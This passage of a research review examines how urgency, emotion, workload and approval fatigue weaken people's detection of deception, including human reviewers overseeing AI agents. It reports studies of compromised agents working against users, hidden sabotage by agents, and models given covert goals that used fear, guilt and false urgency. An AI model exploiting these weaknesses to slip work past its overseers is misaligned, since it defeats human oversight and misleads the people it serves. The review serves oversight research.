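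Baker and colleagues also measured the viewers' emotional intelligence. Viewers with higher scores felt more sympathy for the deceptive speakers and were more overconfident in their judgements. Overall emotional intelligence did not predict how well viewers distinguished honest pleas from false ones, but viewers who scored higher on one part of it, perceiving and expressing emotion, were worse at telling them apart (they had a lower d').

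Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues (2020), in *Veracity judgement, not accuracy*, found a similar link between empathy and poor lie detection. Their first study had only 41 participants, so the size of the link is uncertain. They argue that people can recognise which emotion someone is showing but not whether it is genuine, so an empathetic person correctly identifies a faked emotion but draws the wrong conclusion from it. In their second study, training people to recognise emotions in faces did not improve their judgement.

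Both findings are correlations, so they may reflect other differences between more and less empathetic people. They still suggest that an organisation shouldn't expect emotionally perceptive reviewers to be better at spotting emotional manipulation. But they don't show that it should hire unsympathetic reviewers, who might be worse at other parts of the job.

These studies used video, but a written appeal has no tears or trembling voice. In *Cold-blooded lie catchers?*, Peace and Sinclair (2012) asked 251 students to judge written accounts of positive, negative and neutral events. Overall accuracy was close to chance. When people can barely tell true accounts from false ones, emotion can't make them much worse at it, though it could still change how readily they believe what they read.

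### Emotion and false news

Some studies of news suggest that emotion makes people easier to fool. Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked 409 Americans how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions and then showed them 20 headlines, half true and half false. For nearly every emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, people who felt it more strongly believed more of the false headlines. Their belief in true headlines hardly differed, so they were worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

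On a scale from 1 to 4, the model predicted an average belief in false headlines of 2.45 for people with the strongest negative feelings and 1.50 for those with the weakest. For positive feelings, the figures were 1.96 and 1.34. These results conflict with Forgas's claim that a bad mood makes people more sceptical.

One possible explanation is that Martel and colleagues measured their participants' emotions without trying to change them. People who are often upset may differ from others in ways that also affect what they believe. Careless answers could also create part of the pattern. Most people report little fear in surveys, so someone who clicks at random will look unusually frightened and unusually willing to believe false headlines.

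Martel and colleagues dealt with some of these problems in four further experiments with 3,884 people. They encouraged some participants to rely on emotion when judging headlines, encouraged others to rely on reason, and gave a third group neither instruction. Participants encouraged to rely on emotion believed more false headlines than either of the other groups. This is good evidence that using feelings to judge news is a mistake. It is weaker evidence that simply feeling an emotion makes people easier to fool, since a reviewer can be frightened by a report and still decide to check it against the log.

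Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues, in *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, studied the emotions that headlines themselves provoked. Stronger emotions were associated with a poorer ability to tell true headlines from false ones, except for anger. Anger may be an exception because recognising a headline as false makes people angry. This could also explain why angry readers did fairly well in Chen and colleagues' study. Bago and colleagues also asked some people to suppress or rethink their emotions while judging headlines, but this did not help. If emotion had been causing the mistakes, reducing it should have helped, provided that participants managed to reduce it.

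None of this shows how emotional wording affects belief, because emotional headlines usually make different claims from unemotional ones. A headline about a murdered child is likely to be more upsetting than one about tax rates, and to differ from it in believability, however each is worded. Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, separated the effect of wording from that of the claim by writing more and less emotional versions of the same false headline. In two experiments, people believed the more emotional version less when the headlines appeared without a fact-check.

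This is the cleanest test of emotional framing in the research on news, and it contradicts the usual assumption that emotional language makes falsehoods more believable. But it has a similar limitation to Chen and colleagues' study. Phillips and colleagues changed the wording of false headlines, so their result doesn't show whether emotional wording would make people doubt a true headline just as much. If it would, readers have only become more suspicious of emotional language in general, and a reviewer with that habit could dismiss an honest, urgent warning.

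The doubt may not last either. According to PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, other researchers found that sensational wording made claims less credible at first, but the scepticism faded and people eventually believed them. An overseer who acts on an alarming report days after reading it may remember the claim but forget the sensational language that made her doubt it.

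### Why the results differ

The source of the emotion explains some of the disagreement. The films in Forgas and East's experiment put people in a mood before the liar appeared, and the liar gained nothing from it. In Baker and colleagues' videos, the false pleas created sympathy for the liar. A reviewer who arrives at work feeling gloomy is like the people who watched the films, while a reviewer whom an AI system has made to feel guilty, or a victim frightened by a fraudster's story, is more like the people who watched the pleas. The results from sad films are therefore weak evidence that frightening messages would put reviewers on their guard. The source of the emotion doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Martel and colleagues measured emotions before showing any headlines and still found that upset people were more credulous.

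The effect of an emotion also depends on whether it directs attention towards the evidence or away from it. A reviewer who fears that a program is faulty has a reason to open the log, while one who fears missing a deadline has a reason not to. Most of the experiments classify emotions only as fear, anger or sadness, so their results can't separate these cases. The exception is the work by Schindler and Reinhard, where the same reminder of death seemed to have opposite effects depending on which value people had in mind.

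Readers may also react differently if they recognise emotional language as a tactic. People have years of experience with sensational headlines and may treat them as a sign of poor journalism, which would make the wording a trigger for suspicion in Levine's terms. The people in Chen and colleagues' study were looking for errors of logic and often reported no emotion, so the wording may not have aroused suspicion. This would explain why emotional wording made people more sceptical in one study and less able to find flaws in the other. It is still a guess, because neither result is based on a measure of whether readers thought someone was trying to manipulate them.

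If the guess is right, obvious emotional pressure could be less dangerous to an overseer than a slight change of tone. She might quickly notice a sudden emotional appeal from an agent that normally writes dry technical reports. She would have fewer cues if the agent had always written warmly, or if it only replaced a few neutral words with more reassuring ones.

Researchers could test this by giving reviewers both honest and deceptive reports from an agent, each in a flat and an emotional version with the same facts. Assigning the versions at random would let researchers tell whether the wording caused any difference. Including honest reports would let them separate reviewers' ability to tell deceptive reports from honest ones (sensitivity) from their general readiness to call a report deceptive (criterion). The reviewers would also need access to the agent's logs. In most of the experiments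 described here, people had nothing to check a message against, so the results provide little evidence about whether fear would make a reviewer more or less likely to open the logs.

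## What do victims and near victims of fraud show about urgent lies?

Fraudsters deliberately use haste and distress for gain, whereas in most of the experiments on deadlines and emotion, nobody stood to gain from either. A research review, *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, lists scarce or urgent opportunities among four features that online fraudsters often use. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, describe undercover recordings of telephone fraudsters who claimed that a product was running out and raised the prospect of wealth. Common use doesn't prove that these tactics work, since someone who sends thousands of messages at almost no cost can profit from very few replies.

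### How near victims recognised fraud

*In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) analysed a survey of 2,864 people from a randomly recruited Dutch panel. In early 2021, participants reported which kinds of fraud they had encountered during 2020, such as phishing, fake web shops and requests for money from supposed relatives. About 42% had encountered at least one attempt, and about 16% had become victims.

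Near victims are people who faced a fraud attempt that failed. They described the most memorable attempt in their own words, explained why they had not lost money and said what had seemed wrong. The researchers sorted 934 usable answers into categories, and an answer could fit several.

| What near victims mentioned | Share |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of fraud | 69.0% |
| Wrong or implausible facts | 27.9% |
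| A feeling of distrust | 26.1% |
| A personal rule, such as never paying strangers | 11.7% |
| Private knowledge, such as how a relative behaves | 7.1% |
| Contact with other people | 5.5% |
| A search for information | 4.0% |
| Questions to the fraudster | 2.9% |
| Contact with a bank or card company | 2.2% |

The 69% overstates how many people relied on knowledge alone, because the category also includes clumsy writing, a foreign accent or a wrong email address. These are features of the message, and a reviewer can't expect a language model to make spelling mistakes when it misleads her.

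Only 75 near victims contacted anyone other than the fraudster, and 43 of those contacted the person or organisation the fraudster was impersonating. Their responses varied with the type of fraud. When a supposed relative asked for money, 47% of near victims relied on what they knew about that relative and 21% contacted someone. When the fraudster demanded payment of a false debt, 67% noticed wrong facts, such as a bill for something they had never ordered.

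These answers seem to conflict with the evidence that people usually discover everyday lies through outside information, often long afterwards. In a study by Hee Sun Park and colleagues, which Junger and colleagues summarise, people discovered 32% of lies through information from a third party and 18% through physical evidence. They discovered only 15% at the time of the lie, and 40% more than a week later. Near victims of fraud, by contrast, often recognised the fraud at once, without further evidence.

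Much of this difference comes from whom the researchers asked. Near victims are by definition people who recognised the fraud before paying, while anyone who found out a week later counts as a victim. The liar's manner also played a small role in both studies. Many near victims compared the message with what they already knew, such as how banks contact customers or whether they had any debts. Such knowledge is also outside information, and a conflict with known facts is one of Levine's triggers for suspicion.

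Of 393 victims who answered questions about their most important fraud, 78% had noticed nothing wrong, even in hindsight. When victims suggested how someone could have prevented the fraud, 25% said by looking for more information and 19% by paying more attention. Only three of the 222 who gave a usable answer said they should have taken more time, and one said they should have been quicker. If urgency had cut short searches that victims had already begun, more of them might have mentioned it. However, people may not notice how pressure affected them, and 140 of the 243 victims who thought the fraud was preventable had been cheated in a purchase, where the seller may not have rushed them. One near victim became suspicious because the other person insisted on a quick response.

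Junger and colleagues conclude that knowing about fraud is the best protection. Among people who described a failed fraud attempt, 15% of those who mentioned some kind of knowledge had fallen for a fraud that year, compared with 36% of the others. Of those who had verified information, 27% had fallen for one, compared with 17% of those who had not.

The figures for verification don't show that checking is dangerous, so they give an overseer no reason to leave the log unread. Every attempt in this analysis had failed, so the 27% must have lost money or data in some other incident. The researchers also counted people as having verified information only if they hadn't mentioned knowledge, so the comparison group was mostly people who had already recognised the fraud and had no need to check.

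### Arousal and time limits

Surveys can't easily show whether emotion makes people fall for fraud. For *A Moment's Notice* (2022), Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues surveyed 3,280 Americans, 1,085 of whom had lost money to a scam. Victims reported stronger emotional arousal and about twice as many stressful life events (4.0 compared with 1.9). But losing money may change how people remember their feelings. In *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, a study of mostly female university students, gullibility reliably predicted having been defrauded once the researchers controlled for other traits, but difficulty regulating emotion did not.

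Kircanski and colleagues varied arousal directly by randomly assigning 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 to one of three versions of a computer game. In the exciting version, players lost a large sum and then gradually won money to the sound of clapping. In the frustrating version, they won a large sum and then gradually lost money to the sound of booing. In the calm version, little was at stake. After each of eight rounds, players looked for 30 seconds at an advertisement that US regulators had judged misleading, then rated how much they believed it and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost didn't matter.

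Excited and frustrated players were both more willing to buy than calm ones (p-values of 0.021 and 0.019), but they did not find the advertisements more credible. The effect was no larger in older people. If something similar happens in oversight, an agitated reviewer might be more willing than a calm one to approve a report without finding it more believable. Researchers would not detect this if they only asked reviewers what they believed.

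The evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest, because the main analysis included only 139 of the 231 participants. The researchers kept players in the arousing games only if they had become aroused, and players in the calm game only if they had stayed calm. After that selection, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike, and people who are easily excited may also be keener to buy things. The effect was smaller with everyone included. The researchers also showed no honest advertisements, so aroused players may simply have become readier to buy anything.

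Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, did include honest messages. They asked 170 people in China to judge 16 online situations, half of them fraudulent. Half the participants had a time limit for each situation, set slightly above the average time the others took. The limit lowered total d' from 2.49 to 1.70. Each total appears to be the sum of scores for two kinds of fraud, so the average scores would be about 1.25 and 0.85. If participants had no bias towards either answer, they would catch about 73 frauds in 100 without the limit and 66 with it.

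Time pressure did harm when the fraud threatened a loss, such as a problem with an account, but made no significant difference when the fraud promised a gain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people quickly recognize an offer that looks too good to be true, but need longer to assess a threatened loss. There were only four examples of each kind of fraud, so their peculiarities could also explain the result. If the pattern holds, an overseer should worry more about an agent that predicts damage from a delay than about one that promises a benefit from quick approval. As in the headline experiments, though, the time limit was real and participants had nothing to look up.

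### Urgent wording in simulated phishing

Many organisations send their staff simulated phishing emails and record who clicks. These trials come closer than most lie detection experiments to testing whether people notice deception unprompted, because the emails arrive during ordinary work and nobody asks the recipients to judge them.

Trials have produced conflicting results on whether urgency works. De Bona and Paci (2020), in *A real world study on employees' susceptibility to phishing attacks*, tested 191 employees of an Italian company and found them more vulnerable to emails that used urgency than to those that used authority. *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* reports a much larger trial of nine emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks, in which signs of authority made people more likely to click. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email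 Habits*, conclude from earlier research that authority, urgency and financial appeals can all increase compliance, but their effects vary between populations and workplaces.

Other tactics may work better than urgency. *Social Engineering and Organisational Dependencies in Phishing Attacks* reports a trial with 56,000 participants at a multinational financial organisation. The most effective tactic was social proof, the suggestion that other people have already complied. Authority came second, followed by scarcity, which is closely related to urgency because it implies that an opportunity will soon disappear.

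Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, found no effect of urgency. Over 12 months they sent more than 13,000 emails, based on 31 templates, to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies. Recipients responded unsafely to 5.1% of the emails. The table lists each cue's correlation with unsafe behaviour.

| Cue in the email | Correlation with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|
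| Appeal to helpfulness | 0.070 |
| Apparent sender inside the company | 0.060 |
| Personal details | 0.046 |
| Curiosity | 0.024 |
| Fear | 0.020 |
| Urgency, authority | No meaningful relation (p > 0.7) |

Even the largest correlation, 0.070 for appeals to helpfulness, is small. If half the emails had made such an appeal, it would mean that about 6.6% of those emails succeeded, compared with 3.6% of the rest. On the same assumption, appeals to fear would raise the success rate by less than one percentage point.

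Tóth and colleagues suggest that employees have grown used to urgent messages. They cite De Bona and Paci in support, although De Bona and Paci reported that urgency increased vulnerability. The explanation is still plausible, because the employees received training throughout the year and security courses commonly present urgency as a warning sign. It also fits a study described in *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, in which appeals to authority and scarcity made people who knew they were judging emails more likely to classify an email as phishing. The same cue could therefore make a reader suspicious if she is looking for deception but rush her if she isn't.

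But the null result is less reliable than one would expect from 13,000 emails, because the templates differed in subject, sender and much else besides urgency. The most successful template fooled 36% of its recipients, while two fooled nobody. The trial in effect compared 31 messages, so a few unusually good or bad ones could hide an effect of urgency or create a false one. The problem is worse in the trial with 62,000 employees, which used only nine emails. A better test would randomly assign employees to receive the same email with or without an urgent sentence.

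A low click rate doesn't mean that most employees detect the deception. Hydari and colleagues studied 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 university staff. Recipients clicked on 12.5% and reported 5.6%. In the campaigns that tracked opening, they opened only about 35%, so many who did not click probably never read the message.

People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between employees. Such differences are compatible with Bond and DePaulo's finding that people barely differ in their ability to judge lies, because clicking also depends on a person's job, workload and habits. Reviewers who are equally good at judging lies could likewise differ in how often they stop to check for them.

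### How far an overseer resembles a fraud target

Most fraud targets are amateurs whom a stranger approaches while they are doing something else. An overseer's job is to check, and she can open logs, question the system and refuse its work. She also knows the project, which could help her just as knowing their own debts helped near victims. These advantages should help her do better than the average target.

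Near victims often recognised a type of fraud that they had read about in the news or heard about from a bank. An overseer of AI agents has less general knowledge to draw on. There are far fewer publicised cases of AI agents misleading their overseers, so she may have no familiar pattern to compare a false report with.

An AI system that an overseer works with every day may also be more persuasive than a stranger. The emails that worked best in the trial by Tóth and colleagues seemed to come from inside the company, contained personal details or asked for help. An AI agent at work may have all three advantages without faking any of them, because it works inside the company, has information about the overseer's projects and needs her approval to finish a task. A calm, routine request from such an agent may therefore be more dangerous than an urgent one.

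Overseers, like fraud targets, are often busy with other work. In *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing* (Lawson, 2025), the information systems researcher Milena Head describes a study in which people became significantly worse at spotting suspicious messages when other tasks stretched them mentally. A reviewer supervising several agents at once could have the same difficulty, even if no agent mentions a deadline.

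Fraud targets can usually stay safe by doing nothing, a protection many overseers lack. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, researchers invented a government agency that contacted older people about a possible breach of their retirement accounts. Of those contacted, 68.5% did not engage, while 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of that second group gave personal information. Those who ignored the approach were safe whether or not they recognised it as false. An overseer who ignores an agent's request holds up the work or, if the organisation treats silence as consent, allows the request to go through. She has to decide, and a false deadline makes refusing seem riskier than deleting a stranger's email usually seems.

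## How often do people reviewing an AI's work notice that it is wrong or deceptive?

People reviewing an AI's work often miss its mistakes even when nobody is hurrying or upsetting them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers fixed only 39% of the hidden faults in an AI agent's code. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), people working with agents that served an attacker noticed something odd just 8.6% of the time when their only protection was a notice at the start. The programmers knew that the code might contain faults, while the people with the compromised agents were just trying to finish their tasks.

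### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias, or relying too heavily on a machine's output, could lead a reviewer to approve an agent's report without opening the log. People also tend to favour information that fits what they already believe, whether or not a machine is involved. This confirmation bias could lead a reviewer who does open the log to stop reading once she finds a few lines that agree with the report.

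Stopping early is risky because most of a misleading report may be true. Suppose a report makes ten claims and one is false. If the reviewer checks three at random, the chance that all three turn out to be true is

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 0.70

Suppose also that she began by thinking the report equally likely to be entirely true or to contain one falsehood. Three successful checks should then raise her confidence that it is entirely true from 50% to only 59%:

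0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.59

If she comes away nearly certain, she has read too much into the three checks.

A reviewer may lean towards the AI's answer before seeing it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, give the example of someone who has to find out whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says its intentions are good. She can guess what the model will say, and she probably already thinks it is very capable.

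### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which participants knew the AI was usually but not always right. The studies used 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). The model had already answered the same questions, getting exactly three of each person's four right. Participants chose an answer, questioned the model freely and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers.

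Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong. In 72 of those 192 cases (38%), the participant still finished with the right answer, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. In 20 of the 72, the model had supported the right answer when the participant asked. In only 40 of the 192 cases (about one in five) did participants reach the right answer by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the model told them. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that could keep a false story consistent.

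Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not raise their overall accuracy. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

In the second study, people could look things up. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, while freelancers with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the listed points were likely to be useful for a non-expert to investigate.

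After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Another explanation is that web searches may turn up misleading material on the same questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. Participants did move towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not simply copying it.

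Ten other people answered the questions without help from AI. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two of the ten scored higher than everyone in that group, and two scored lower than almost everyone in it. Seeing the answers may have brought both good and bad researchers' scores closer to the AI's own 75%, though ten people are too few to show this.

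In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a model did better than the model alone or people working without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on factual questions if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. That takes no skill at spotting the model's errors, and it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question they can.

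*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, could do better together than either could alone, and found a similar pattern. On 122 questions where the model had been least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. The model alone did about as well as the people who had its help.

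Most of the improvement came from accepting good advice. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it answered wrongly, a gain that could be due to chance. Participants also gave too much weight to the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

Some test questions asked people to detect deception. In the Hidden Agenda set, people tended to recognise attempts to trick someone into doing something unsafe, and their majority verdict was right 83% of the time. In the SHADE-Arena set, which includes sabotage by AI agents, it was right only 42% of the time. People noticed signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI was better than people at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. Each set had only about 60 questions, but the difference suggests that no single detection rate applies to every kind of AI deception.

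Xu and colleagues also tried having the model divide each question into smaller ones and pass the hardest to people. This did not improve accuracy on deception. For one conversation, the model wrote questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An overseer who lets an AI choose what she checks could miss a deception in the same way.

### Faults in code that seems to work

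Dissanayake and colleagues studied people who were responsible for an agent's work and could test it. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite a hidden fault in two. One hidden fault made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

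The researchers followed what participants did in the 71 usable tasks with hidden faults.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways, for a total of 28. Few failures came from not checking. In 23 tasks, participants did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In five, they had the evidence on the screen but didn't understand it. Opening the log may not be enough if a reviewer doesn't know what to look for.

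Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the fault. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Spending longer may have helped them find faults, but finding a fault also gave them more to do.

After seeing how their first three programs had performed, participants fixed 51% of the hidden faults in the next three, up from 28%. They recognised more faults when they checked, but did not check more often. Practice and feedback could both have contributed.

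People may stay alert only briefly after seeing the agent fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task contained a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The 39% average also depends on which faults the researchers chose, because success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The faults were mistakes rather than attempts to deceive, but an agent trying to pass off unfinished work would also need code that ran and passed the obvious tests.

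### People who were not looking for deception

Li and colleagues came closer to testing unprompted detection. Their 303 participants each did three tasks with AI agents, such as choosing a job candidate, answering emails or preparing a medical report. The researchers set up every agent to work against its user, as if an outsider had compromised it. A tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on the task. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

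Participants who saw only a general notice about risks at the start noticed something in 8.6% of cases and correctly described what had gone wrong in 2.7%. Before the experiment, 75.3% of all participants were confident they could perceive problems with AI. The more confident participants noticed problems about as often (8.0% of the time) as the less confident ones (8.9%).

The 8.6% is probably a share of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe it as a share of participants. They list 183 people in that group, who would have done 549 tasks at three each, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. Elsewhere they report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. Both figures can be right if the 28% counts people who noticed something in at least one of their tasks. However, the paper is inconsistent about group sizes, so its exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

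In this experiment, participants who reported more stress during a task noticed problems about as often as those who reported less (8.2% and 8.4%). This is weak evidence about pressure, because nobody deliberately hurried or frightened the participants, and a task can be stressful for many reasons.

### Why 8.6% and 47% measure different things

The judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis correctly identified 47% of lies, about five times the rate at which Li and colleagues' participants detected deception. The two rates are not directly comparable because the judges had to call every message a lie or a truth, and would have identified about half the lies by tossing a coin.

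Li and colleagues' participants did not have to judge honesty, so someone who never thought about deception would have scored zero, however good she was at recognising it when asked. The 8.6% therefore combines how often people became suspicious, how well they judged, and whether they remembered and mentioned their doubts afterwards. Truth-default theory would predict a low figure, but the low figure could also mean that the agents' output contained few signs of trouble.

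Unlike the 47%, the 8.6% has no false alarm rate to compare it with, because every agent was compromised. If people working with honest agents had reported something unusual in 5% of tasks, participants would have shown some ability to tell compromised agents from honest ones, but a rate of 9% would have shown no such ability. A fairer comparison would include honest agents and ask half the participants, before they began, to judge whether each agent was trustworthy. The difference between the two halves would show how much people miss because they don't think to question an agent's trustworthiness.

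### Experts and warnings

Li and colleagues argue that expertise can make people easier to deceive. Among participants who saw only the opening notice, those with advanced computing knowledge noticed something in 6.8% of cases, compared with 9.6% for the others. In one coding task, the rates were 0% and 8.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of an agent's output and take the process behind it for granted.

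The evidence for this is thin. If the percentages refer to tasks, the overall difference is 14 of 207 against 33 of 342, which could easily be due to chance. People with postgraduate degrees also noticed problems less often than those with less education (4.6% against 10.7%), and that difference is harder to attribute to chance. But education is not the same as expertise in the task. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%. Those groups were also small, with seven and six people, but the result makes sense because finding a fault in code requires understanding the code. An organisation shouldn't replace its expert reviewers because of Li and colleagues' result.

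Li and colleagues also tested two stronger warnings. Some participants saw a reminder beside every response from the agent, and they noticed something in 20% of cases. Others had to acknowledge an alert before continuing when the agent produced suspicious output. They noticed something in 25% of cases and correctly described the problem in 17.2%. Only 24% of the people who received the opening notice recalled seeing it.

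The alert worked best where checking was easy. It raised the share of cases in which people noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, and from 6.3% to 40% in a task on writing cover letters. The share rose only from 7.9% to 15% when people had to check travel options, and from 9.3% to 15% when they had to check emails. After an alert interrupts them, people still have to find out what is wrong, and they may give up if that takes too much work.

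The experiment tested warnings under favorable conditions, because the researchers knew that every agent was compromised. A real warning system would sometimes interrupt honest work. Because the experiment included no honest agents, it is also unclear whether the alerts made people better at telling deceptive agents from honest ones or only more willing to suspect any agent.

Participants who saw the reminders or alerts but still missed the attack often said they trusted AI agents more afterwards. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. A reviewer could make the same mistake at work by assuming that a system with many visible safeguards would have alerted her to any problem.

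### Workload, deadlines and repeated approvals

Two interview studies from October 2026 describe why people stop checking. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before running their experiment. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

Deadlines led some people to skip checking an AI's work. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, describing a job due in three hours, said "I'm not going to read anything". He would have the agent generate the code, test it and send it off. Another often approved an agent's requests without much thought when rushing to finish. These were ordinary work deadlines, rather than an AI's claims that something was urgent. The accounts fit experiments in which time limits made people rely more on AI advice, but the interviewees described skipping checks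 altogether.

Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they deliberately checked less when the stakes were low or the AI had done well before, which is often sensible. Others realised only later that they had skipped checks. One said of very busy times, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Reviewers can't decide to slow down if they don't know they have stopped paying attention.

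Workload has a similar effect. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the wider problem of agents producing more work than people can review. It warns that this can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails.

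Agents often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. People who see many such requests may start approving them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring because the requests all looked alike.

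Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its requests. This doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests, because if 95% of them were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 95%.

Reading a request may not help much if the request is hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a short command can run a long script that the user never sees.

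*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that people approve unwanted actions even when each request is clear. Yan asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The agent hid nothing, so the experiment tested whether people would stop overreach, not whether they could spot deception. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Nearly nine in ten allowed a call to an airport to confirm a flight, which many may have thought helpful. Without that call, the approval rate was 32%. About a third allowed the agent to read private messages.

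Fewer requests did not make people more careful. In another group, an automated reviewer handled eight harmless actions and left ten for people to decide on, and they approved 46% of the unrequested actions. This suggests that cutting the number of requests is not enough if people remain willing to approve them, though it doesn't disprove approval fatigue, because a session of about 11 minutes gives people little time to grow tired. People may also have assumed that the automated reviewer had already removed anything dangerous.

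Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people check more closely either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

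Developers who read an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Code review can miss an action such as reading a password file, which may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67% said they checked an agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps, but that could include people who read the agent's own explanation of its work without checking any independent record of what it did.

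## Do AI systems use urgency and emotional appeals, and do these change decisions?

AI systems use urgency and emotional appeals, mostly when someone instructs them to or when a product earns money by keeping people engaged. Conversations with persuasive AI systems also change what people believe and choose, but it is less clear that urgency or emotion causes those changes. In the largest experiment, a model that used manipulative cues in 30% of its replies changed people's minds on public policy only slightly more often than one that used them in 9%.

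### How often AI systems use such cues

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two fictitious health supplements. Some talked to a model that had a covert goal of winning them over to one option and was told to use manipulative cues. Others talked to a model that had the same covert goal but was told instead not to deceive them or invent information. A control group read cards that favoured one option instead of talking to an AI.

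A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency or scarcity, false promises, pressure to conform, maligning other groups, making people doubt their sources of information, and making people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only the covert goal. Appeals to fear, maligning other groups and appeals to guilt were the most common.

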